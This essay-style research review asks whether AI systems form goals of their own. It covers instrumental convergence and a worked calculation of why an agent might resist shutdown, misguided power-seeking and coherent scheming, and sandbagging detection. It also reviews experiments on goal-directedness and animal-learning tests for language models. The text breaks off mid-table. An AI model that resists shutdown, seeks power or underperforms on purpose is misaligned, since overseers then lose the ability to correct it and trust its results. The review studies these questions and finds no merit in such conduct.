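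On this account, concern for consequences should grow with the share of reinforcement learning in training, the length of the tasks and the amount of general problem-solving they require. The essay accepts that training on prediction offers some protection against this, because it comes first, seems to have more influence and can instil a helpful character that barely hinders a system in solving a mathematics problem. It predicts that developers will overcome that protection with further training because systems that pursue outcomes are useful.

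On this view, goals come from training rather than from capability itself. But the early signs the essay proposes are weak evidence. A model may avoid distraction during a task or start by getting the access it needs, for example by logging in to a server, but any competent agent would do both to complete an assigned task.

### Why many goals might favour survival

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Writers on AI risk now call this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal preservation (an agent keeping its final goals from changing). Yudkowsky's reference entry *instrumental convergence* applies the same reasoning in reverse. Someone who found a huge machine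 strung with superconducting cables would not need to know its purpose to infer that advanced aliens had built it, since such a machine would be useful for many purposes.

A small calculation shows how the argument works for survival. Suppose an agent stays in operation with probability *s*, and its goal then comes about with probability *p*. If somebody switches the agent off, the goal comes about with probability *q*. Overall,

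P(goal) = sp + (1 − s)q

Raising *s*, the agent's chance of staying on, helps whenever *p*, the chance of reaching the goal if it stays on, is greater than *q*, the chance if it is shut down. This holds whatever the goal. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0, raising *s* from 0.8 to 1 raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0.72 to 0.90. But if the engineer would replace the agent with another copy that had a 0.85 chance of finishing the repair, the same effort would raise the chance only from 0.89 to 0.90, and even a small drawback to resisting could cancel the gain. If the agent's goal is to do what the engineer currently wants, and the engineer wants it off, staying on defeats the goal.

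All this assumes that the agent already has a final goal. The argument predicts what such an agent would do next, but gives no reason to think that a system acquires final goals as it becomes more capable. *Against Instrumental Convergence* objects to this assumption. It grants that a system built to maximise a simple utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) would usually seek resources, but denies that most possible minds are like that. Any behaviour maximises some function, as a defender could reply, but this doesn't show that a system will seek resources. A motor that only twitches maximises the function that scores twitching at one and everything else at zero, and there is no reason to expect it to start gathering resources.

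Self-protection presupposes a goal, but that goal can be assigned. An agent that guards its server may be doing so to finish a repair that an engineer assigned to it, so self-protection alone isn't evidence that the agent has a goal of its own.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. If the repairing agent gives up on the payments at noon and starts work on the search page, it isn't then neglecting the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the goal of repairing the payments. One might object that if the agent learns at eleven that someone will change its goal at noon, it still has the old goal for an hour and can see that the change will leave the repair unfinished. Even so, the argument removes one reason to expect a more rational agent to be more persistent.

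### Where the goals come from

A satellite navigation program works out a new route after every wrong turn, whatever the address, and switches as soon as the driver enters a different one. A system can therefore pursue a goal flexibly without having goals of its own. A language-model agent has far more freedom in choosing means, and its assigned goal is often vaguer, but it might still pursue only goals that people give it.

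Some of the steering can also happen outside the AI. A person can ask a model for a plan, carry out the first step, run into trouble and come back for advice. Together they keep returning to one goal, while the model only answers questions. Commercial pressure works against this arrangement, because a person in the loop is slow and expensive, and buyers want systems that reliably get results. But buyers usually expect a reliable system to obey them too. Cars became much more powerful and also safer, because safety technology improved even faster than engines. The comparison with cars assumes that people can keep control of the AI, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

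Some philosophers go further and deny that an agent working entirely alone has goals of its own. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane writes that real agency requires goals that don't derive from a human's. He grants that AI agents can devise complex and unexpected subgoals, but says these mean nothing apart from the human aims they serve, just as running past a defender means nothing apart from trying to score. He thinks living things generate goals because their minds develop out of keeping their bodies alive. The football comparison shows that a subgoal gets its purpose from a larger aim, but not that an agent drops the subgoal once that purpose is gone. An agent might go on updating its copy of the payment records long after the repair, and the manager would have the same practical problem even if the updating was meaningless.

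Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, instead distinguishes AI agents from organisms by where their purposes come from. He holds that both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. At present, people impose an AI agent's purposes from outside, while an organism's purposes arise in nature, "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". Shea finds this natural source missing from current AI systems "even when they start pursuing non-aligned goals". An agent that kept compiling a history nobody wanted could thus have a self-directed goal but no purpose of its own in Shea's sense.

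A system doesn't have to be alive to meet the criterion, though only living things now do. Shea thinks AI systems could develop purposes of their own and sees "tiny hints" of this already. But he thinks people could instead build ever more powerful tools, so in his view greater capability doesn't lead to purposes by itself. Shea (2026) similarly argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agent-like as they gain ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified around a purpose, and that engineers will have to supply these through design or training.

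Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set a stricter standard in 2009, with three conditions for agency. The first is individuality, which requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does when it builds and repairs its membrane. It is hard to say what the individual would be in a language-model agent. Many agents can share one set of weights, the scaffold is an ordinary program, and the text is a record of what has happened. None of these maintains itself. The second condition is asymmetry, which requires the agent to be the source of some of its interactions with its surroundings instead of merely undergoing them. An agent that issues hundreds of commands between two messages from its user arguably meets this condition.

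The third condition, normativity, requires that an agent's actions can succeed or fail by the agent's own standard. For the simplest organisms, that standard is staying alive. If an AI agent botches a repair, it fails by the engineer's standard but runs just as well afterwards. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer to meeting the condition.

Many philosophers oppose these accounts, holding that a history of selection or learning can set a standard of success for a system, as natural selection made pumping blood the function of the heart. If so, reinforcement learning might give a model purposes too, and Shea would need to explain why the model's history doesn't count. By contrast, the evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, rejects both concepts even for organisms. If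 he is right, biology offers no clear case of natural purpose to compare machines with. Devaluation tests won't settle these disputes because they don't reveal where a desire came from.

### Is instrumental convergence too vague to test?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (October 2026), Arepo attacked the survival argument for a different reason. Arepo argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is a sweeping prediction made without data, and that such predictions have usually failed. The thesis may be too vaguely defined to have predicted anything, and Arepo suspects that nobody can repair it. Even on the most generous reading, Arepo finds it a poor guide to how AI systems behave. The critique opens with a remark by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair", though Gallow has himself used decision theory to examine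 the thesis.

The complaint is fair when the thesis is used loosely. No observation could count against the thesis if an agent that gathers resources confirms it and one that doesn't is just not capable enough yet. Heyes and Dickinson likewise demanded that claims about animals' beliefs be open to contrary evidence. Arepo also objects to how people have applied the thesis to the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI safety test turned into a real attack on a software platform. A single incident could hardly confirm the thesis anyway, because it concerns what many different goals have in common.

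Defenders of the link can also use an older argument that general intelligence depends on behaviours useful for many goals, because without them every intelligent system would have to specialise in one goal. This is plausible for gathering information or checking one's work, but it doesn't follow that taking control from people is also useful for many goals.

A better reply is to make the thesis specific enough to be proved false. The equation above implies that an agent which protects itself only for the sake of a task should stop once it learns that another copy will do the task equally well. The training account implies that two models of equal capability should differ if one had much more reinforcement learning on long tasks. Both predictions could turn out false, so the charge that the thesis predicts nothing doesn't apply to these versions, which are much narrower than the claim that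 any advanced AI will seek power.

### Seeking power without a good reason

Omohundro's argument concerns agents that seek power because it would help them. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that models may seek power even when it would not help them, and describes models whose plans have no plausible chance of success. The usual scenarios require at least a plausible chance. Joe Carlsmith, for example, has distinguished plans to gain power that would very probably work from plans that are riskier for the AI.

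Such a model could have picked up its tendency in either stage of training. It may have taken on the role of a power-seeking character in its training text, or reinforcement may have taught it to seek power for its own sake. If many tasks go better once the agent has a password or administrator's rights, training will repeatedly reward it for getting them, and it may keep doing so even when they serve no purpose. Taylor adds that models are much better at contained tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, than at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. A model could therefore carry out a dangerous step competently as part of a plan that has no chance of working, and Taylor expects this to become a danger before well-planned takeovers do.

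Some of this behaviour closely resembles the habits of heavily trained rats. An agent with long practice at collecting passwords might keep collecting them even on a machine that will be wiped in a minute. An observer who saw only the collecting might think the agent had a plan.

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same unevenness. Conceptual reasoning here means the kind people need when they can neither run an experiment nor write a proof. williawa argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weakness in this reasoning does much to keep them from becoming coherent schemers. The weakness is also almost independent of overall capability. If so, scores could rise for years without bringing coherent goals, which might then appear fairly quickly once this one ability improved.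 Taylor and williawa could both be right, because poor judgment prevents good schemes but not bad ones.

### What each view predicts

Few of these writers specify what an experimenter should see, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their premises.

| View | Persistence | Behaviour without a task | Task against survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks require wanting (Soares) | Grows with skill at long tasks and holds up against new kinds of obstacle | If the second claim is right, the agent returns to some target that nobody assigned | The agent treats shutdown as an obstacle to its target |
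| Instrumental convergence | A goal lasts because the agent guards it | None in particular until the agent has a final goal | The agent protects itself only as far as this helps its goal |
| Goals come only from people | Lasts as long as the instruction stands | The agent stops, or reads the silence as a vague request | The agent follows its instructions, including an instruction to stop |
| Misguided power-seeking (Taylor) | Practised moves continue after they have become useless | The agent acquires access or resources with no workable plan for them | The agent sometimes resists even when resisting cannot succeed |

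Shea's view has no row because it concerns the source of purposes and is compatible with a wide range of behaviour.

Persistence is the least useful measure for distinguishing between these views. Soares expects more capable models to persist more, but so does anyone who thinks models are simply getting better at doing what people ask. A rise in persistence would mainly count against the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent systems become less coherent. A more informative test is to withdraw the instruction halfway through a task and see whether the agent carries on.

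An agent that pursues a project without being given a task is stronger evidence against the view that goals come only from people, provided that the prompt really contains no task. One odd project would prove little, since a model trained on fiction may just be imitating stories about bored machines. It would be more convincing if the agent returned to the same project after interruptions and under differently worded prompts. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish an apparent goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises one.

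Conflicts between task and survival best distinguish the views, because the experimenter can change the agent's reasons one at a time. Suppose an agent resists being switched off during a repair, and the experimenter credibly tells it that another copy will finish the work just as well. If the resistance stops, the agent was probably resisting in order to finish the repair. If it continues, the agent may value staying on for its own sake, or it may be resisting from habit. The experimenter can then make shutdown equally likely whether or not the agent resists, which is contingency degradation applied to survival. An agent that wants to stay on and understands the new arrangement has no reason to resist, whereas habitual resistance should continue at first.

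## Experiments on how fully models pursue an assigned goal

An agent that gives up halfway through a repair may lack the skill to finish it, or may have the skill and not use it. Because its success rate is the same in both cases, researchers who want to find out how hard a model works at an assigned goal also need to estimate how well it could have done.

An early interim report, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024), did not use such an estimate. It counted competence as part of goal-directedness, because an incompetent agent with a bad goal does less harm. The models it tested bargained with a simulated seller and chose projects for a simulated business. GPT-4o generally did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the business simulation, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by overspending its budget, while GPT-4o made fewer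 than one. A commenter objected that this was a general test of capability. The objection is fair, since a model that overspends may just be bad at arithmetic.

GPT-4o did poorly when the most profitable project was illegal or went against the company's values. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn suspect that its training to be harmless was responsible. If so, GPT-4o could have earned the money, but another aim kept it from doing so. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a later paper by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies agents that stray from their goals over time.

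### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

score = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Each term is an average result on the task. "Random" is the result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the best expected result for an agent with the model's skills. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that uses all its relevant ability scores 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model.

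Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The model's towers average 16.7 cm, but given how well it can measure blocks, they should average 17.2 cm. Its score is

(16.7 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0) = 1.7 / 2.2 = 0.77

An agent that knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. The model's average is 0.8 cm lower, but only 0.5 cm of that gap lowers its score, because the other 0.3 cm comes from its limited ability to measure. A model that measured less accurately and averaged 16.4 cm out of a possible 16.5 would score 0.93, even though its towers would be shorter.

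Everitt and colleagues call this score goal-directedness, but it doesn't measure whether behaviour adjusts to its outcome. A rat that pressed a lever at full speed purely out of habit would also score 1, as long as pressing still produced food.

The correction for ability solves one problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is both random and the best it can manage, and a measure that only compares behaviour with the best available could not distinguish the two. In the formula above, "full use" equals "random" for the stone, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. That seems right for something with no choices to make. Rajcic and Søgaard still doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is often unclear whether a mouse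 wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.

### The blocks world

The models write commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks in a simulated world. Each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The prompt describes this error and sets no limit on the number of measurements. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.4 cm for the average of four.

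There are four main tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The model only has to state its answer.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and build it. Each command has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the reply.
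- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate full use, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task. For information gathering, the simulation works like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error that the model made when its only job was to estimate one block.
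3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

If the blocks are 9.2, 8.4 and 8.1 cm high and the errors are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 cm, the estimates are 9.1, 8.1 and 8.3 cm. The simulated agent therefore picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 17.3 cm, when 17.6 cm was possible. The simulations for the other tasks also use measurements of how well the model lists possible divisions, adds up heights, chooses the best option from a list and builds to a given plan.

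### What the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks (three, four or five). They tried reasoning models too, but these kept making up the environment's replies. They also excluded runs that went on too long, usually around 100 steps, which may overstate the smaller models' performance because those models failed to finish more often.

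Most of the models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that required measuring, the data did not show conclusively that they fell short. The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

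More skilled models did not always score higher. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly from a given plan, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan, and this lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on that combined task, but they scored very high because they built about as well in it as when they only had to build.

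The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that the score reflects a lasting property of each model. But the tasks share blocks, commands and several skills, so some agreement was likely anyway. Similar rankings on tasks as different as block building and bookkeeping would be better evidence. Everitt and colleagues ideally want hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

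### Is unused ability a lack of effort?

A model might do worse on a larger task only because it has more text to process. To test this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models measure the blocks one at a time, as separate assignments within a single conversation, and then build. The models generally did better than in the ordinary task, even though the text was at least as long, so length was not the main cause of their weaker performance there.

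Another possibility is that the models cannot combine their skills. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents that get most individual steps right frequently fail the task as a whole. In the blocks world logs, the models nearly always had the right general approach, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best. Poor combination of skills could explain a bad plan, but it's a less convincing explanation for why a model measures a block only once when it knows it should measure again.

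The score also depends on models using their full ability when tested on the separate skills. If the model in the example had measured single blocks just as carelessly, the estimate for full use might have been 16.7 cm, which would have given it a perfect score of 1. *GDM paper*, a short online commentary on the study, suggests using the score to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. That would work only if the model underperformed more on the whole task than on its parts.

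Even when a model really does underuse its abilities, this may be because developers trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly. Such training gives it a reason not to measure a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while looking for food. A score below 1 may therefore mean that the model pursues its assigned goal weakly, or that another aim competes with it.

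Everitt and colleagues tested whether encouragement would help Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information-gathering task, as it should if effort is the problem. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its results stayed well below the estimate for full use of its capabilities, which is puzzling because its average score on this task was close to 1.

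*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such messages on five models, most of them older or smaller. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or that effort was futile reliably reduced its effort and the quality of its work, as another model judged them. Promises of money, threats and appeals to purpose had mixed effects. The results for discouragement are ambiguous, however, because a user who says the answer doesn't matter has changed the assignment, and a model that then does less work may be doing what the user wants.

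### Rebuilding a fallen tower and measuring again

Everitt and colleagues included two tests of persistence that resemble experiments on animals. In the first, the model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a certain height. The model is told that strong winds caused the fall and that it can stop or start again. In one run, a GPT-4 model lost its tower at five blocks and stopped because of the wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at eleven, started again and stacked all 15. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order as on the main tasks. But they couldn't predict whether the wind would strike again, so a model that stopped may have been less persistent or may just have judged success less likely.

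The second test counts how many measurements a model takes before it reports the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues liken it to the progressive ratio test, although here each measurement takes the same work but adds less accuracy than the one before. Halving the error takes four times as many measurements, so if one measurement gives an error of 0.8 cm, reaching 0.4 cm takes four and reaching 0.2 cm takes sixteen. The comparison has limits because a model doesn't get tired, as a rat does when it keeps pressing a lever. The model may instead stop when its answer reaches a length that it learned in training was enough.

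Repetitive output is a bigger problem. If a language model's context contains the same command ten times in a row, the most likely continuation may be the same command again. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes this self-reinforcing repetition in reasoning models and reports that the reasoning becomes circular before the wording repeats. A model in such a loop could take a hundred measurements for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The loop can arise without the action ever having been rewarded, so it isn't a habit in the biologists' sense.

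Everitt and colleagues saw loops mainly in the weaker models, so they compared medians instead of means. If nine runs stop after 5 measurements and one loops until 95, the mean is 14 and the median is 5. The medians ranked the models much as the main tasks did, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the means showed much less of a pattern. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models. If a newer model keeps going for longer than an older one, some of the difference could therefore be looping.

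A model could also follow a fixed routine. Everitt and colleagues publish two runs of the measuring task by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one with a discouraging message and one with an encouraging one. The model stopped after five measurements in both, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a run with neither message. Three selected runs are weak evidence, but a model that always took five measurements would seem moderately persistent regardless of how useful they were.

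A better test is to make further measurement pointless and see whether the model stops. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a budget of 60 noisy measurements to find the best of many simulated candidates, such as protein variants. The models could measure a new candidate or repeat one they had already tried. On a computer-generated set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats. Two simple scripted strategies spent 24% and 38% on repeats and found better candidates than any of the models. Without noise, a repeat could reveal almost nothing, but the same three models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, which suggests that they had been repeating measurements because they couldn't think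 of new candidates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault. It spent only 14% on repeats and often chose a candidate it had measured once. So more persistence isn't always better, even for the assigned goal. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) models tendencies such as risk aversion in this way, with success most likely when the tendency is neither too strong nor too weak. Ability and tendency together predicted models' results better than either alone, but the paper did not test persistence.

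*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often keep consulting a source after judging it useless. When allowed to answer without evidence, one small model, Qwen3-8B, stopped sooner, whether or not the evidence justified stopping.

Counting only new, correct work also avoids the loop problem. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find between 10 and 100 distinct items in collections of software files, while a hidden checker rejected duplicates. In the simplest setup, 88% of GPT-4.1-mini's submissions were duplicates and it completed one task out of 36. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 completed 11 each, although GPT-5.4 submitted far fewer duplicates. Cai and colleagues then used a scaffold that recorded what the agent had submitted, skipped pages it had already seen and prevented it from stopping early, and the three models completed 26, 26 and 25 tasks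 respectively. Much of the apparent difference in persistence between GPT-4.1-mini and the other two models was therefore a difference in keeping track of their work, which ordinary software could do for them.

### Does fuller use come with greater capability?

The blocks study does not clearly show whether more capable models pursue an assigned goal more fully. Everitt and colleagues found only a weak relation between the scores and performance on the tasks, and GPT-4o shows that a model can be very good at a skill without using it fully. But the two highest-scoring models were also the newest. Eight models from three companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from differences in the companies' training methods.

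Some models also already score close to the maximum. *GDM paper* reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and above 70% for GPT-4, so these tasks could hardly show whether later models pursue assigned goals more fully. Harder tasks could, but only if researchers can divide them into parts and use a model's performance on the parts to calculate how well it should do on the whole.

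No one seems to have published a rerun of the blocks study on models from 2026. The closest study is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* by Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026). They used seven ordinary test scores to predict how well each of 15 models would track information, choose actions and recover from errors as an agent in a simulated bank. They based each prediction on models from other families. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted score, 68.5 out of 100, but it scored 54.8, the second lowest. Claude Fable 5 exceeded its prediction by 8 points. The models ranked in much the same order by the gap between predicted and actual scores when Guo and colleagues divided the tasks into groups.

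Guo and colleagues also had three models continue from the same saved points in earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly broke the bank's rules in more cases than the other two, while Fable 5 seldom did. Telling the models to check the requirements before acting did not change that order. These differences between models are a looser measure than the score in the blocks study, which compares a model with its own best work. Gemini 3.1 Pro may lack some skill that the seven tests missed, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a highly capable model automatically pursues an assigned goal fully.

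The goal came from a prompt in all these experiments. Everitt and colleagues point out that they did not measure whether models pursued any other goals, including those from training. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn expected that a capable model with goals of its own could also pursue goals from a prompt, since developers train models to follow instructions. Even if they are right, a model's skill at pursuing prompted goals is not evidence that it has any others.

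## Animal learning tests given to language models

Unlike the devaluation and contingency experiments on animals, the blocks tests never changed the value of an outcome or the effect of an action. Researchers have begun to adapt animal tests to language models, but a language model differs from a rat in ways that can invalidate a test without anyone noticing.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

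An experimenter can devalue a food reward by letting a hungry rat eat its fill, because the rat wanted food before the experiment began. This doesn't work with a language model, which has no hunger. Points or coins have value for a model only because a prompt or earlier training gave them one.

A language model's training text also includes descriptions of the tests. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) show why this matters in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* In an earlier experiment, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire had risen after a story about a traumatic event and fallen after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber gave the same texts to three models from other companies and asked how a person who had read them would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may have been in a state resembling anxiety, or it may have written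 what its training text made likely, and the earlier experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or put them into comparable states. None of the studies of machines trained on text had used a test to rule out the second explanation.

Developers train models to follow instructions in prompts, so a model can respond to a remark that the experimenter meant as information as if it were an instruction.

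A rat that has learned to press a lever still knows how the next day, but a model doesn't carry what it learns in one conversation into the next unless further training builds it into the weights. This matters for tests of habit because a model that learns in context can reread the evidence before every move.

Language models have a major advantage over animals as experimental subjects. Unlike rats, copies of a model are identical when an experiment starts, and the experimenter can record everything each copy reads and does from then on.

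Psychologists who study animals have long had to adapt tests to unfamiliar subjects. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recall that dogs once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects because the container that experimenters used to move the reward distracted them. Language models similarly seem bad at adding large numbers, partly because they take in text in chunks that split the digits awkwardly. Tests can also make a subject seem more capable than it is. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to his owner's unintentional cues.

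An experimenter should first check that the model has the abilities the task requires, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does. The experimenter should also vary details that should not matter, such as the names and order of the options. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2025) makes a related argument for changing an agent's surroundings and observing how it acts, instead of relying on performance scores.

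### A devaluation test for an agent

Suppose an agent runs a simulated workshop with two machines, and its prompt asks it to finish with as many credits as possible. A devaluation test could go like this:

1. Learning from consequences: nobody tells the agent what the machines make. By running them it finds that one produces copper parts and the other glass parts, and that a buyer pays five credits for either. The experimenter sometimes switches one machine off, so that the agent gets practice with both.
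2. Devaluation without an instruction: with both machines locked, the agent receives a few parts of each kind to sell. For one copy of the agent, copper parts now fetch nothing. For an identical copy, glass parts fetch nothing. No message announces the change.
3. Test without feedback: the machines come back, but the parts drop into a sealed crate, and the agent sees neither parts nor payments. The experimenter counts how often each copy runs each machine.

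If the copy with worthless copper runs the copper machine 20 times in 100, and the copy with worthless glass runs it 80 times, the agent's choices clearly depend on what the parts are worth. If both copies run it 50 times, the choices don't depend on the parts' worth. Sealing the crate serves the same purpose as withholding pellets from a rat.

Passing the test would show that the agent had combined two things it learned separately: what each machine makes and how many credits each part now sells for. It would show this only for an assigned goal, because the prompt gave the agent its reason to earn credits.

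Telling a model that follows instructions that copper parts are now worthless, instead of carrying out the second step, is very close to ordering it to stop using the copper machine. A model that had only read a description of the workshop, and had never run it, would probably give the same correct response. Passing would therefore show that the model had understood a sentence, but not that it had been running the machine because of what the parts were worth.

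Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after seeing it, by watching someone else get one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could consciously see it. When it appeared too briefly for that, the first two groups still reacted, but those who had been told about the shock did not.

Failing the test is more informative when the subject has been told that the outcome is now worthless. In another study that Schulz and Scheuber discuss, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were told that some outcomes had become worthless, but they kept responding to get them more often than healthy people did. An agent that kept making copper parts after reading that nobody would buy them would be behaving similarly, provided it had understood the message.

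The test is fairly easy if the agent learns the whole game within one conversation, because everything it needs is in the context. The agent also has little chance to form a habit there. Schulz and Scheuber propose a harder version in which rewards change the language model's weights. They would train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length, devalue the outcome with or without telling them, and then test both copies without feedback.

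If only the copy with long training keeps responding, and it still knows which response earns which outcome, the failure looks like habit. If both copies keep responding and neither has learned the outcomes well, weak knowledge is the more likely cause. A third, untrained copy would read a written description of the training history. If it behaved like the trained copies, their behaviour would be no evidence that training did more than a description could. Even with these comparisons, behaviour alone may not show whether a model is acting from habit, because it can solve such a simple task in many ways. Schulz and Scheuber would rely most on disabling the internal route from cue to response, but researchers can rarely isolate such a route in current models.

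Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment. The preprints posted since June 2025 don't seem to include a completed devaluation study of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), though one may exist elsewhere. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiles tendencies that recur in agents across everyday tasks, but these aren't necessarily habits in the biologists' sense, since an agent may always check its work twice because checking helps.

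The closest early result comes from a 2023 study in which Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a choice task in text. Its choices showed signs of planning with a model of what each action leads to. In people, this kind of planning is associated with sensitivity to devaluation, so GPT-3 might have passed a devaluation test. But evidence that it planned towards a reward doesn't show how it would act once the reward lost its value.

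Outcome devaluation can be used to test language models, with some changes. The prompt has to give the outcome its value, as hunger does for a rat, and the agent has to discover for itself that the outcome has lost that value. Researchers also have to test an untrained copy of the agent to see how much of the result a description alone could explain.

### Rewards that arrive whatever the model does

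Contingency degradation should be easier to adapt because it does not change the reward's value. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, in which Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The method comes from experiments in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a second dog got the same shocks but could not stop them.

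In Schulz's game, a copy gives two answers, each A or B. All copies had already learned to answer B and then A. For one copy in each pair, that sequence now brought a reward with a probability of 0.9, and any other sequence with a probability of 0.1, so the contingency was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other copy received the same rewards as the first whatever it answered, so its contingency was zero.

Over eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards gave the learned answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and their twins gave it in only 634. This resembles a rat pressing less once food comes free, but a learner acting purely from habit would have changed in the same way. Schulz deducted 0.2 points for starting with B, to represent the effort of pressing. A copy that got its rewards anyway therefore scored higher by starting with A, and the training procedure strengthened whichever answers scored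 higher.

A second experiment removed the fee, but Schulz wrote out the answers in advance, so neither copy could stop giving them. He then measured how fast the copies learned something new. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had followed its answers learned faster, by an average of 8.67 percentage points over the early part of the new task. When one trained agent is given several tests in a row, the first will therefore probably affect the rest.

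Contingency degradation can also be adapted. A proper version would let the agent choose freely and charge it no fee. It would also give the agent some rewards regardless of what it did, and compare rewards of the kind it was already earning with rewards of another kind, as the marmoset experiment did with juices.

### Reversal learning

Reversal learning needs much less adaptation, and researchers have already tried it on fairly recent models. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and the Flash version of Gemini-3 choose between two planets 250 times. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. At first one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. The chances then became equal, and later the reverse of the original. The game moved to the next stage once the model had mostly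 chosen the planet that counted as correct, or after 16 choices at the latest. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change and a list of all earlier choices and results.

All three models almost always stayed with a planet that had just won, more than 93% of the time. They differed much more in what they did after losing. These are the averages when the stages came in a fixed order, along with those of a human reference group:

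| Player | Changed planet after a loss | Choices of the old planet after a reversal | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
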